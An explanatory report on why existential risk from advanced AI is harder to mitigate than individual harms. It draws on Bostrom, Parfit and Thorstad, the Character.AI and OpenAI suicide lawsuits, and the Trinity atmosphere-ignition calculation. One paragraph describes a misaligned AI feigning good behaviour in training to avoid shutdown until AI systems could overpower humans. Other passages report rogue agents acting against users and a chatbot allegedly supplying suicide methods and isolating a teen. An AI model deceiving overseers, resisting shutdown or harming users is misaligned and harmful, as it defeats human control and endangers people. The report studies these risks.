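# Existential risk from advanced AI and why it is harder to mitigate than harm to individuals

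## What existential risk is and how it differs from harm to individuals

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term dates from the early 2000s, and researchers have applied it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and, increasingly, advanced artificial intelligence, meaning AI systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could still recover. Courts, insurers and safety engineers mostly deal with harm to particular people, which someone notices, traces to a cause and pays for.

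A common argument about advanced AI has three steps. First, risks to humanity as a whole differ in kind from everyday harms. Second, the usual ways of reducing harm work badly on such risks. Third, whether anyone can manage the risk therefore depends largely on the companies that build the most capable models. A person can accept one step and reject the next. The first step is also ambiguous, because "differ in kind" could mean that such risks are harder to handle, morally worse, or both.

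### Scope and intensity

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks into six categories by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk: one person, a local group such as a nation, or all of humanity and its successors. Intensity is how badly the outcome would affect each member of that group, and it can be endurable or terminal. An endurable outcome may be dreadful, but people can recover from it or find ways to cope. A terminal outcome kills them or permanently prevents them from living the sort of life they hoped for, as a life sentence in prison does.

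| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom left a third measure, probability, off the grid. He defined it as the best estimate people can make at the time, so a danger can count as real when people decide what to do, even if physicists later prove that it never existed.

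Fewer disasters belong in the bottom right cell, for existential risks, than it might seem. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable global risks, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities it hit, but it would not be existential. An outcome can still be existential if some people survive. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) lists several ways humanity could live on but lose the chance of a good future, including a collapse without recovery and a stable world regime that blocks all further progress. Bostrom conceded that the concept is partly a value judgement, since people have to decide what a good future would have been. Extinction is the clear case, and most calculations in the literature cover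 only extinction.

Scope in this grid is the number of people affected, which leaves out a distinction that matters in law. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and classifies it by whose interest is set back. Her example is a facial recognition system that makes more mistakes with people of colour. A man whom the police wrongly stop because of it suffers individual harm, since he is an identifiable person with a grievance. Collective harm is the sum of the harms to everyone in his position. Societal harm is a setback to an interest of society at large, over and above that sum. Even people the system never scans have an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally.

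Smuha separated societal harm from individual harm because European law leaves much of the enforcement to individuals who can prove they were harmed. People harmed by AI often do not know it, cannot prove the causal link, or find that their own share of the damage is too small to justify a lawsuit. Societal harm also tends to appear late and to come from many organisations doing the same thing, none of which feels responsible for the total. The standard remedies therefore already struggle with harms far smaller than extinction. Smuha proposed borrowing from environmental law, with impact assessments before the fact, public monitoring, and rights to sue without proof of personal injury, but these measures all require a society that has survived to carry them out.

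Writers on the subject describe two main ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The first is misuse. Bostrom worried in 2002 that a fanatic or a tyrant might engineer a virus with a long latency and a high death rate. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents but lacked the technology and expertise. A sufficiently capable AI model might supply some of what such a group lacks. The second is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Developers train a system by scoring its outputs, and the system may learn a different aim that also happens to score well. In one experiment that Shulman and Thornley describe, researchers trained a model to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level.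 When they moved the coin, the model kept running to the right. A far more capable system with a wrong goal might work out that it would achieve less if people switched it off. It might then behave well throughout its training and act on its real goal only when AI systems together had enough power to defeat any human response. The damage could come suddenly or build up over many years. None of this shows how likely misuse or misalignment is to cause such a catastrophe.

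### Bostrom's four reasons

In this report, "ordinary mitigation" means the usual way of dealing with danger, in which people notice a harm, trace its cause, compensate the victims, correct the product and deter a repetition. Bostrom gave four reasons why a similar approach fails for existential risks.

First, people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error alone, because seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it requires survivors. They need foresight and a willingness to pay for precautions against something that has never happened. They can still learn from near misses, events that did little damage but showed how much greater damage could occur. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Since no such event has ever taken place, they rely on the near miss of the Cuban Missile Crisis, on statistical extrapolation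 and on trends in technology. Somebody has to judge whether such a proxy resembles a real catastrophe, and experts can disagree about that indefinitely.

Bostrom's next reason concerns institutions and attitudes. People learned caution from dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, influenza, wars, and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal. Some of these were appalling, but they all left survivors who could learn from them. Since nobody has ever witnessed an existential disaster, Bostrom expected people's fear of one to be badly calibrated. In his 2013 paper, he also warned that people could be too afraid or fear the wrong thing. Few institutions are good at acting on hypothetical dangers. Governments can use speculative alarms to justify aggression, oversized security services or the loss of civil liberties, and Bostrom thought that clumsy attempts at foresight could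 easily leave the world in more danger.

Reducing existential risk is a global public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they contributed, so each party is tempted to leave the work to others. Even a large country that made the world safer would receive only a small part of the benefit. An AI company has even less incentive, because it bears the whole cost of delaying a product while its competitors share the added safety.

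The last of the four is the stake of future generations. If their welfare counts, the harm of an existential catastrophe grows by a further factor, whose size depends on how heavily one discounts the future. Bostrom later argued that people who might live in a thousand years would gladly pay the present generation to be careful, but cannot. Even a world government acting for everyone alive would receive only a small fraction of the benefit.

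### Two hazards with the same expected toll

Numbers make the first two reasons easier to judge. Suppose that a familiar product kills about 8,000 people a year in separate accidents, while a new technology kills nobody in a normal year but has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive. The technology's expected toll is 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 deaths a year. A planner who looked only at expected deaths would rank the two hazards equally.

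After ten years, the accidents have caused some 80,000 deaths. Investigators can sort them by place, model and circumstance, and relatives can go to court. If the accidents are independent of each other, chance alone will shift the ten-year total by only a few hundred, so a repair that prevented even two per cent of the deaths would show in the figures. The probability that the technology has caused no event at all in that time is 0.999999¹⁰, or about 0.99999.

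Ten years without a disaster are weak evidence that the technology is safe. If the chance of a disaster that killed everyone were one in a hundred a year, rather than one in a million, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths a year, yet a decade without one would still have a probability of about 0.90. A company that halved a one-in-a-million risk could not prove it from its record, which would almost certainly look the same if the company had made the risk a hundred times greater.

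The figure of one in a million must then come from analysis, which can be wrong. Bostrom argued in 2013 that when a study finds a tiny probability, most of the risk may lie in the chance that the study is wrong. If there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis contains a serious flaw, and the real annual risk in that case is one in a thousand, that possibility alone adds another one in a million and doubles the estimate. Accident figures don't need this correction because they come from counting deaths.

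### Whether the difference is also moral

Many writers on existential risk believe that it differs from harm to individuals morally as well as in what people can know and do about it. They usually start from a comparison that the British philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984 and that Bostrom quotes. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before, but people disagree about which gap is wider. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the second would kill about 80 million more. Parfit nevertheless thought the gap between the two wars was "very much greater" than the gap between peace and the first war. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, the Earth should stay habitable for at least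 another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last one per cent would also prevent all the human history that could have followed.

If Parfit is right, the existential hazard above is far worse than the accidents. Bostrom calculated that if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there would be at least 10¹⁶ lives. A one-in-a-million chance each year of losing those lives is an expected loss of ten billion lives a year, compared with 8,000 from the accidents. Bostrom himself concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives.

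Most people do not share Parfit's view that the gap between near-extinction and extinction is the larger one, at least when they first meet the question. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of it to members of the British public, with 80 per cent killed instead of 99. Among those who ordered the three outcomes as expected, only 23 per cent agreed with Parfit. The share rose to 44 per cent when the victims were zebras, to 50 per cent when the researchers reminded people of the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they described a long and wonderful future for any survivors. People seem to focus on the immediate deaths, and many change their answer when prompted to think further ahead, though this does not show whether they should.

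Laypeople's priorities seem harder to change. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. A second sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Briefly teaching people to multiply probabilities by stakes did not change how they set their priorities.

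Some philosophers agree with the public's first answer. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2020) separated four things that might make extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to people now living, and traumatise them. She is a contractualist, who asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allows the act. On her view only harms to existing people count, because someone who never exists has no complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to arguments of this type, which assume that nonexistence cannot harm a merely possible person. This is a long-standing disagreement in population ethics, and it shows no sign of ending. If only existing people count, killing everyone would still be the worst possible massacre, but killing the last one per cent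 would add 80 million deaths and no further loss, and the two hazards would be equally bad.

The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom cites, takes a position in between. He saw the future of humanity as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty, as they do to their own plans. On that view, extinction destroys something of value even if unborn people have no claims. Shulman and Thornley think governments can set policy without settling this dispute. They argue that because a nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI disaster could kill billions of living people, standard cost-benefit analysis justifies far more government spending on prevention, even if future generations count for nothing. They add that the argument from future lives goes too far, since following it would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on the living for tiny reductions in risk.

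David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, disputed the calculations while granting for the sake of argument that future lives count in full. He argued that 10¹⁶ lives will exist only if humanity survives for ten million centuries, each with its own dangers. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many of those who worry most put this century's risk around a hundred thousand times higher. A reduction that looks tiny over the whole period therefore requires an immense reduction in the risk per century, and most of it would have to be made by future generations, whom nobody today controls.

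His second criticism concerns background risk. If every century carries the same chance *r* of extinction, a humanity that survives the present century can expect (1 − *r*)/*r* more. That is four centuries at a risk of 20 per cent and ninety-nine at 1 per cent. With a billion people alive at a time and lifespans of a hundred years, four centuries hold 4 billion lives, far fewer than 10¹⁶. So the more dangerous people believe the world to be, the less they gain by removing any single danger. Thorstad reworked a published estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological threats, one version of which put the cost of saving a year of life at $18 to $50. A background risk of 20 per cent a century raised this to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. A background risk of 1 per cent left the original figure unchanged. His third criticism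 is that the population may shrink, since standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below the billion that Bostrom took as a cautious assumption.

Thorstad's result depends heavily on risk staying high for ever. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a blog post from December 2025, challenges that assumption. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a civilisation can reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10 per cent chance that ours would get there if it escaped the danger at hand. The value of escaping then falls by a factor of a hundred, from 10¹⁶ lives to 10¹⁴. The arithmetic is sound, but as a commenter on the post observed, it makes the case for reducing risk depend on the belief that some future technology could make civilisation almost indestructible, and people who doubt this have little reason to be moved by the large numbers.

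Existential risk differs morally from harm to individuals only on some views, and the size of that difference depends on guesses about the very distant future. The practical difference is how much we can learn from experience, which doesn't depend on those views or guesses. Suppose someone cares only about people now alive and considers 8,000 accidental deaths a year exactly as bad as a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction. After ten years, they would have 80,000 accidental deaths to learn from and almost certainly no extinctions.

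### Five conditions for ordinary mitigation

Ordinary mitigation relies on five conditions, which are easy to overlook because everyday accidents nearly always meet them:

1. Someone sees the harm.
2. Someone can trace its cause.
3. Someone remains to respond.
4. Compensation can make up for the loss, at least in part.
5. People can use the lesson next time.

When a car's faulty brakes kill a driver, the police record the crash and an engineer finds the defective part. The family, the regulator and the manufacturer are all still there afterward. The manufacturer recalls the remaining cars and pays damages, which cannot undo the death but support the driver's children. The threat of lawsuits also makes other manufacturers check their brakes.

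A harm can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Smuha's societal harms mostly fail the first two, because the damage is diffuse and many organisations contribute to it, but society could still respond if it understood what was happening. A war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave people who could respond and remember, but nobody able to compensate them. Extinction rules out the last three by definition, even if people saw it coming. Existential outcomes short of extinction are less clear. People would be alive under a permanent tyranny, or under AI systems they could no longer switch off, so the third condition has to mean that someone still has the power to act. A near miss may meet every relevant condition, because it leaves witnesses, evidence and time, and little or no harm to compensate.

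## Chatbots and suicide, a harm that lawsuits and product changes can reach

Since 2024, families in the United States have sued the makers of AI chatbots over the suicides of people who had confided in them. Of the serious harms that people attribute to AI, these deaths are the most like a car crash caused by faulty brakes, because each has a named victim, a company to sue, and often a written record of what the chatbot produced. Even so, the cases have moved slowly, and nobody has yet proved in court that a chatbot caused a death.

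### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk to artificial characters, most of them designed by other users. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded the company in 2021 and returned to Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal, as Harrison Dupré recounts in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Weeks later, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 after long and intimate conversations with the app's characters. She alleged that the app was defective and had caused his death.

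Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, follows the case through the court record. The defendants' main arguments were that the First Amendment's protection of free speech ruled out all of Garcia's claims and that the app was not legally a "product". The second argument matters because a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if nobody there was careless. Google added that it had only invested in the company behind the app and provided services to it.

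In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. She also ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. The ruling allowed Garcia to start gathering evidence but did not decide whether her allegations were true.

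The parties in Garcia's lawsuit told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and Garcia permanently dropped the case on 15 October 2026, almost two years after filing it. Her settlement and those of several other families ended their suits before any court ruled on who was to blame, and the terms of hers are not on the public docket. As of late October 2026, Moen could find no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

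Character.AI filed for bankruptcy three days before Garcia dropped her case. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* emphasises high development costs, so the lawsuits may have been only part of the cause. Law360 puts the company's debts at more than $50 million and Disney's opening bid at $20 million. Anyone with an unsettled claim against the company now has to compete with its other creditors. This limits damages, and the limit matters much more when the losses are larger.

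### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that the chatbot became his closest confidant within months. It also alleges that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from opening up to his mother and offered to help him write a note.

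The parents blame OpenAI's product decisions for making ChatGPT remember personal details from earlier conversations, imitate human empathy and tend to agree with whatever the user expressed. They also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release the model, GPT-4o, sooner. They asked for damages and a court order requiring better safeguards for minors.

OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, OpenAI said in its answer to the lawsuit that Raine had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years and had written that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. It argued that the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse" of ChatGPT (quoted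 in TechSpot), because its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using the chatbot in the way it was programmed to work.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The complaint describes ChatGPT suggesting that Raine seek help and then continuing the conversation, so more than a hundred referrals are compatible with most of what his parents allege. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The two sides mainly disagree about how much weight to give the referrals when the same chatbot also gave harmful answers.

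No jury has considered that question. In February 2026, over the Raines' objection, a judge combined their suit with eleven others in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order also paused every case until a new judge took over. By July there were about two dozen suits. Lawyers expected at least 50, and Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. Another suit, which Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October, concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

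States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were not. A state can usually bring such a claim without having to prove the hardest part of the families' cases, that the chatbot caused a particular death. Smuha recommended similar public enforcement for harms that individuals struggle to prove. Many of the claims also repeat those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers and social media, so the lawyers were applying lessons from an earlier product.

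### From one death to the next user

Raine's death meets the five conditions for ordinary mitigation better than most harms from AI, though it meets none of them perfectly. The first is that someone sees the harm. His parents learned what had happened by searching his devices after he died, and the complaint argues that OpenAI's role would otherwise have stayed hidden. It also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. If that is right, the company had the warning signs months before anyone acted on them. The software was also fallible, and reportedly gave the last photograph he uploaded a risk score of zero.

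The chat logs make it much easier to trace the cause. Investigators of a suicide rarely have a dated transcript of months of private conversation, including everything the other party wrote. But a transcript cannot show what Raine would have done without the chatbot. A California jury would have to decide whether the product was a "substantial factor" in his death, and the same messages support both sides. His parents say the messages show that the chatbot drew a vulnerable boy away from his family, while OpenAI says they show that he was in danger long before he used it.

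Money can help a family and punish a company, but it can't help the person who died. For that person, the third and fourth conditions fail as completely as they would in an extinction. Mitigation is easier than in an extinction because the conditions still hold for everyone else, and the parents, courts and lawmakers were there to protect the next user.

The companies changed their products long before any trial and without a court order. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, acknowledging that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. The following month it introduced parental controls, with alerts for parents when a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a later feature that lets adults name someone for the company to notify. Character.AI went further and stopped under-18s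 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November 2025, as ABC7 News reported in *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Publicity and the prospect of damages seem to have been enough to prompt these changes, although the companies might have made some of them anyway.

California then imposed general duties on operators of "companion chatbots", meaning those that can meet a user's social needs. Megan Garcia had campaigned for the law, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human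 and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They still have to connect the injury to the violation, but a missing protocol is easier to prove than a defective design. But a company can comply with the law even if its protocol works badly, and the reminders do not apply to a child the operator believes is an adult. In the same month, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have restricted children's access to chatbots.

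### How common the conversations are

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Platformer calculated that this is about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Around 560,000 users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million showed signs of an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. These groups may overlap, so the figures cannot be added to get a total.

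These numbers do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Platformer compares them with an American survey in which 12.6 per cent of 18- to 25-year-olds reported serious thoughts of suicide during 2024. The survey covers a whole year and measures something less severe than planning or intent, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who were already suicidal, and some of them will die whatever the product does. The chatbot could have made things worse for some of them and helped others, and a count of conversations does not show which.

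The same post, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), reported that an updated model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the changes. The reduction was about 65 per cent for conversations about suicide and self-harm, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*. In a separate set of difficult cases, clinicians found 52 per cent fewer bad answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, the model Raine had used.

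The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable responses on OpenAI's suicide-related tests rose from 77 to 91 per cent. This is a large improvement, but about one response in eleven still failed. The tests were deliberately hard, so ordinary conversations probably go wrong less often.

OpenAI chose the standard and ran most of the tests. It measured replies rather than deaths, so its figures cannot show whether fewer users died. The company has not published newer rates to check the trend against. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and described new tests that simulate long conversations, but it did not update the 0.15 per cent figure. If that rate still held, the number of people would have grown to about 1.35 million a week.

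Despite these gaps, a company with this much data can learn quickly. Among 1.2 million people a week, lowering the share who receive a bad reply by one percentage point would mean about 12,000 fewer people receive one, and the company could detect the difference within days from a reasonably sized sample. A company that halved a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would have no similar change to measure.

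### The tragedy of the uncommons

California passed SB 243 less than two years after Sewell Setzer's death. Governments have rarely acted that fast on catastrophes that have never happened. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues that people neglect rare catastrophes, the "uncommons" of his title, because they have no experience of them to learn from. He contrasts this with the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains from taking more. Societies can learn from that damage and agree on rules.

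He names three causes of this neglect. One is the "unavailability heuristic", a variation on the well-known psychological finding that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. Anyone who has read about Adam Raine can picture a teenager alone with a chatbot late at night, but nobody can remember an extinction, so the danger of one seems remote whatever its actual probability.

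The next cause is "mass numbing", the tendency of people to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. The chatbot cases show something like it. The figure of 1.2 million people a week is far more alarming than any single case, but Setzer and Raine, with their names, photographs and grieving parents, came to stand for the problem. A risk to eight billion people has no particular victim to grieve for.

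The last is "underdeterrence". OpenAI has to expect that another death will bring another lawsuit, so it has a financial reason to improve its safeguards. The threat of a lawsuit weakens as the possible damage grows beyond what a company could pay, and it disappears if the disaster would leave no court to hear the case. Executives would still have strong personal reasons to avoid a disaster that would kill everyone, including them. But the law would put little or no additional pressure on those who underestimate the danger or think a competitor will create it anyway.

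Wiener concludes from this that the best argument for taking precautions against such events is that people cannot learn from them, and that uncertainty alone is a weaker reason. When Character.AI became popular, nobody knew how months of intimate conversation with software would affect a lonely 14-year-old. That uncertainty was serious, but companies and legislators could correct their mistakes afterwards, and to some extent they did. The correction came too late for the first victims, which is a good reason to test products for teenagers more carefully before releasing them. An extinction would leave no later users to benefit from a correction.

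He also warns that precautions can create new dangers. A chatbot that ended every conversation at the first mention of suicide would be easy to defend in court, but it might cut off someone who had nobody else to talk to. OpenAI can compare different approaches and see how users respond. A government that chose the wrong precaution against a global catastrophe might never discover its mistake, or might discover it only after the precaution had caused another catastrophe.

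Wiener also suggests that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, the reverse of the usual pattern for vivid and familiar dangers. Much of the public alarm about AI in 2026 concerns harm to children, which is the kind of vivid danger he expects people to fear, so this alarm does not clearly contradict him. Polls about worry over AI in general cannot separate that fear from fear of extinction. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues that covered extinction, people ranked preventing it below everyday concerns such as healthcare and education, which fits Wiener's expectation better.

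The state lawsuits are more mixed. Bernard and Hendrix report that most of the examples in them involve violence, suicide, bad medical advice and children's data. But the states also complain about "rogue" AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. Iowa has made OpenAI's testing of such agents a separate charge. Researchers had warned for many years about AI systems escaping human control before any attorney general took an interest. The states had a real event to cite because OpenAI had recently admitted to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This fits Wiener's explanation quite well, since officials responded to the danger once there was an example to remember. It also suggests that the gap between experts and the public can narrow before a catastrophe if a smaller incident comes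 first and people recognise the resemblance.

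## Whether the first atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists in Berkeley, California, was working for the American programme that became the Manhattan Project and built the first atomic bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could start a reaction in the air that would spread around the planet. If it could, the first test would kill everyone, and the physicists had no smaller incident to learn from. They correctly concluded that this could not happen, but they worked in secret and without measurements of some of the quantities that mattered.

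### From Berkeley to the first test

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium or plutonium. The Berkeley group was also discussing a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of fission would make light nuclei fuse and release even more energy. Teller pointed out that air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei can also fuse. Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, recalled the discussion in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, called igniting the atmosphere a "terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men talked at Compton's lakeside house in Michigan and decided they needed experiments to rule it out.

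Bethe meanwhile worked through the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", which soon persuaded Teller and Oppenheimer. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the question to Emil Konopinski for a more thorough calculation. Bethe maintained that the answer was clear well before the first test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945. But Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists had to rely on theory. Shortly before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said Fermi only wanted to relieve the tension. Bethe himself worried that a part he had helped to design would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

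### Why the air does not burn

Like a fire, a fusion reaction in air spreads only if it heats the material next to it faster than the heat escapes. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed. Each fusion releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The fragments fly off and heat the nuclei around them, which could then fuse too.

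The fragments also heat the electrons in the air, and hot electrons give off X-rays. Air that hot is transparent to X-rays, so their energy escapes a small pocket of it almost at once and doesn't help keep the reaction going. Fusion can continue in the Sun because radiation there takes millions of years to get out.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret report of August 1946 that Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. They compared how fast fusion would produce energy with how fast radiation would remove it, over a wide range of temperatures. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV and, in one version, that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided.

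Even so, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The three physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It was very large at lower temperatures but shrank as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Writing for the public five months earlier, Bethe (1946) had put the temperature of the air around a bomb at roughly a million degrees, about 100,000 times lower. Heating enough air to the dangerous temperature would have required a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, the size of a ball 12 metres across. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would widen the margin further.

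The report, written a year after the Trinity test, still did not rule out some less simple kind of burning. It recommended further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

Later work confirmed the answer. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that they fuse less often than the report had assumed. In 1975, the Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the calculation with modern computers. Batzel's *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975), a letter from the laboratory's director, describes the work. The physicists simulated an explosion of 375 megatons, more than seven times as powerful as the largest bomb ever detonated, and again exaggerated the fusion rates. The reaction died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent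 to the energy of the explosion.

### Three in a million

Popular accounts of the episode often include a probability. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Other accounts give different figures, the highest ninety times the lowest. Horgan gives one in three million, while *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI, gives three in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal.

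There are good reasons to doubt all of them. Bethe later wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus, questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The 1946 report also contains no such probability. Its safety factor compares two rates of energy, so a factor of 1.6 does not correspond to any particular chance of disaster.

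Compton may still have had some limit in mind. Buck quotes him as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, that rules out any risk. But nobody can prove that a risk is zero, so anyone who wanted to go ahead would have needed a threshold, even an unspoken one. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Many wartime planners would have accepted that number to end the war sooner. Most of the people at risk lived in countries that had no part in the decision.

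### Deciding for everyone

If the physicists had been wrong, nobody would have survived Trinity to correct the mistake. They could study the separate reactions in a laboratory, but the only complete test was to explode a bomb. Trinity's success did not settle the question for larger bombs. Bethe wrote in 1946 that he expected future bombs to be safe in this respect, but he called a new analysis before each test of an improved design "absolutely essential".

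In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the philosopher Toby Ord observes that wartime secrecy ruled out external review, so the calculation received less outside scrutiny than a typical academic paper. The physicists also believed their country needed the bomb, which gave them a motive to find it safe. They had an even stronger motive to get the answer right, since they would have died with everyone else, but people can deceive themselves about dangers to their own lives too. Ord suggests that the project could have appointed one team to argue against going ahead and another to analyse the problem from scratch, and both could have worked in secret.

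The secrecy continued after the war. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist who helped take the measurements at Oak Ridge, recalled that nobody had told him directly why they mattered. The 1946 report stayed classified until the 1970s. The public learned of the question only after the United States had dropped two bombs on Japan, when Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported.

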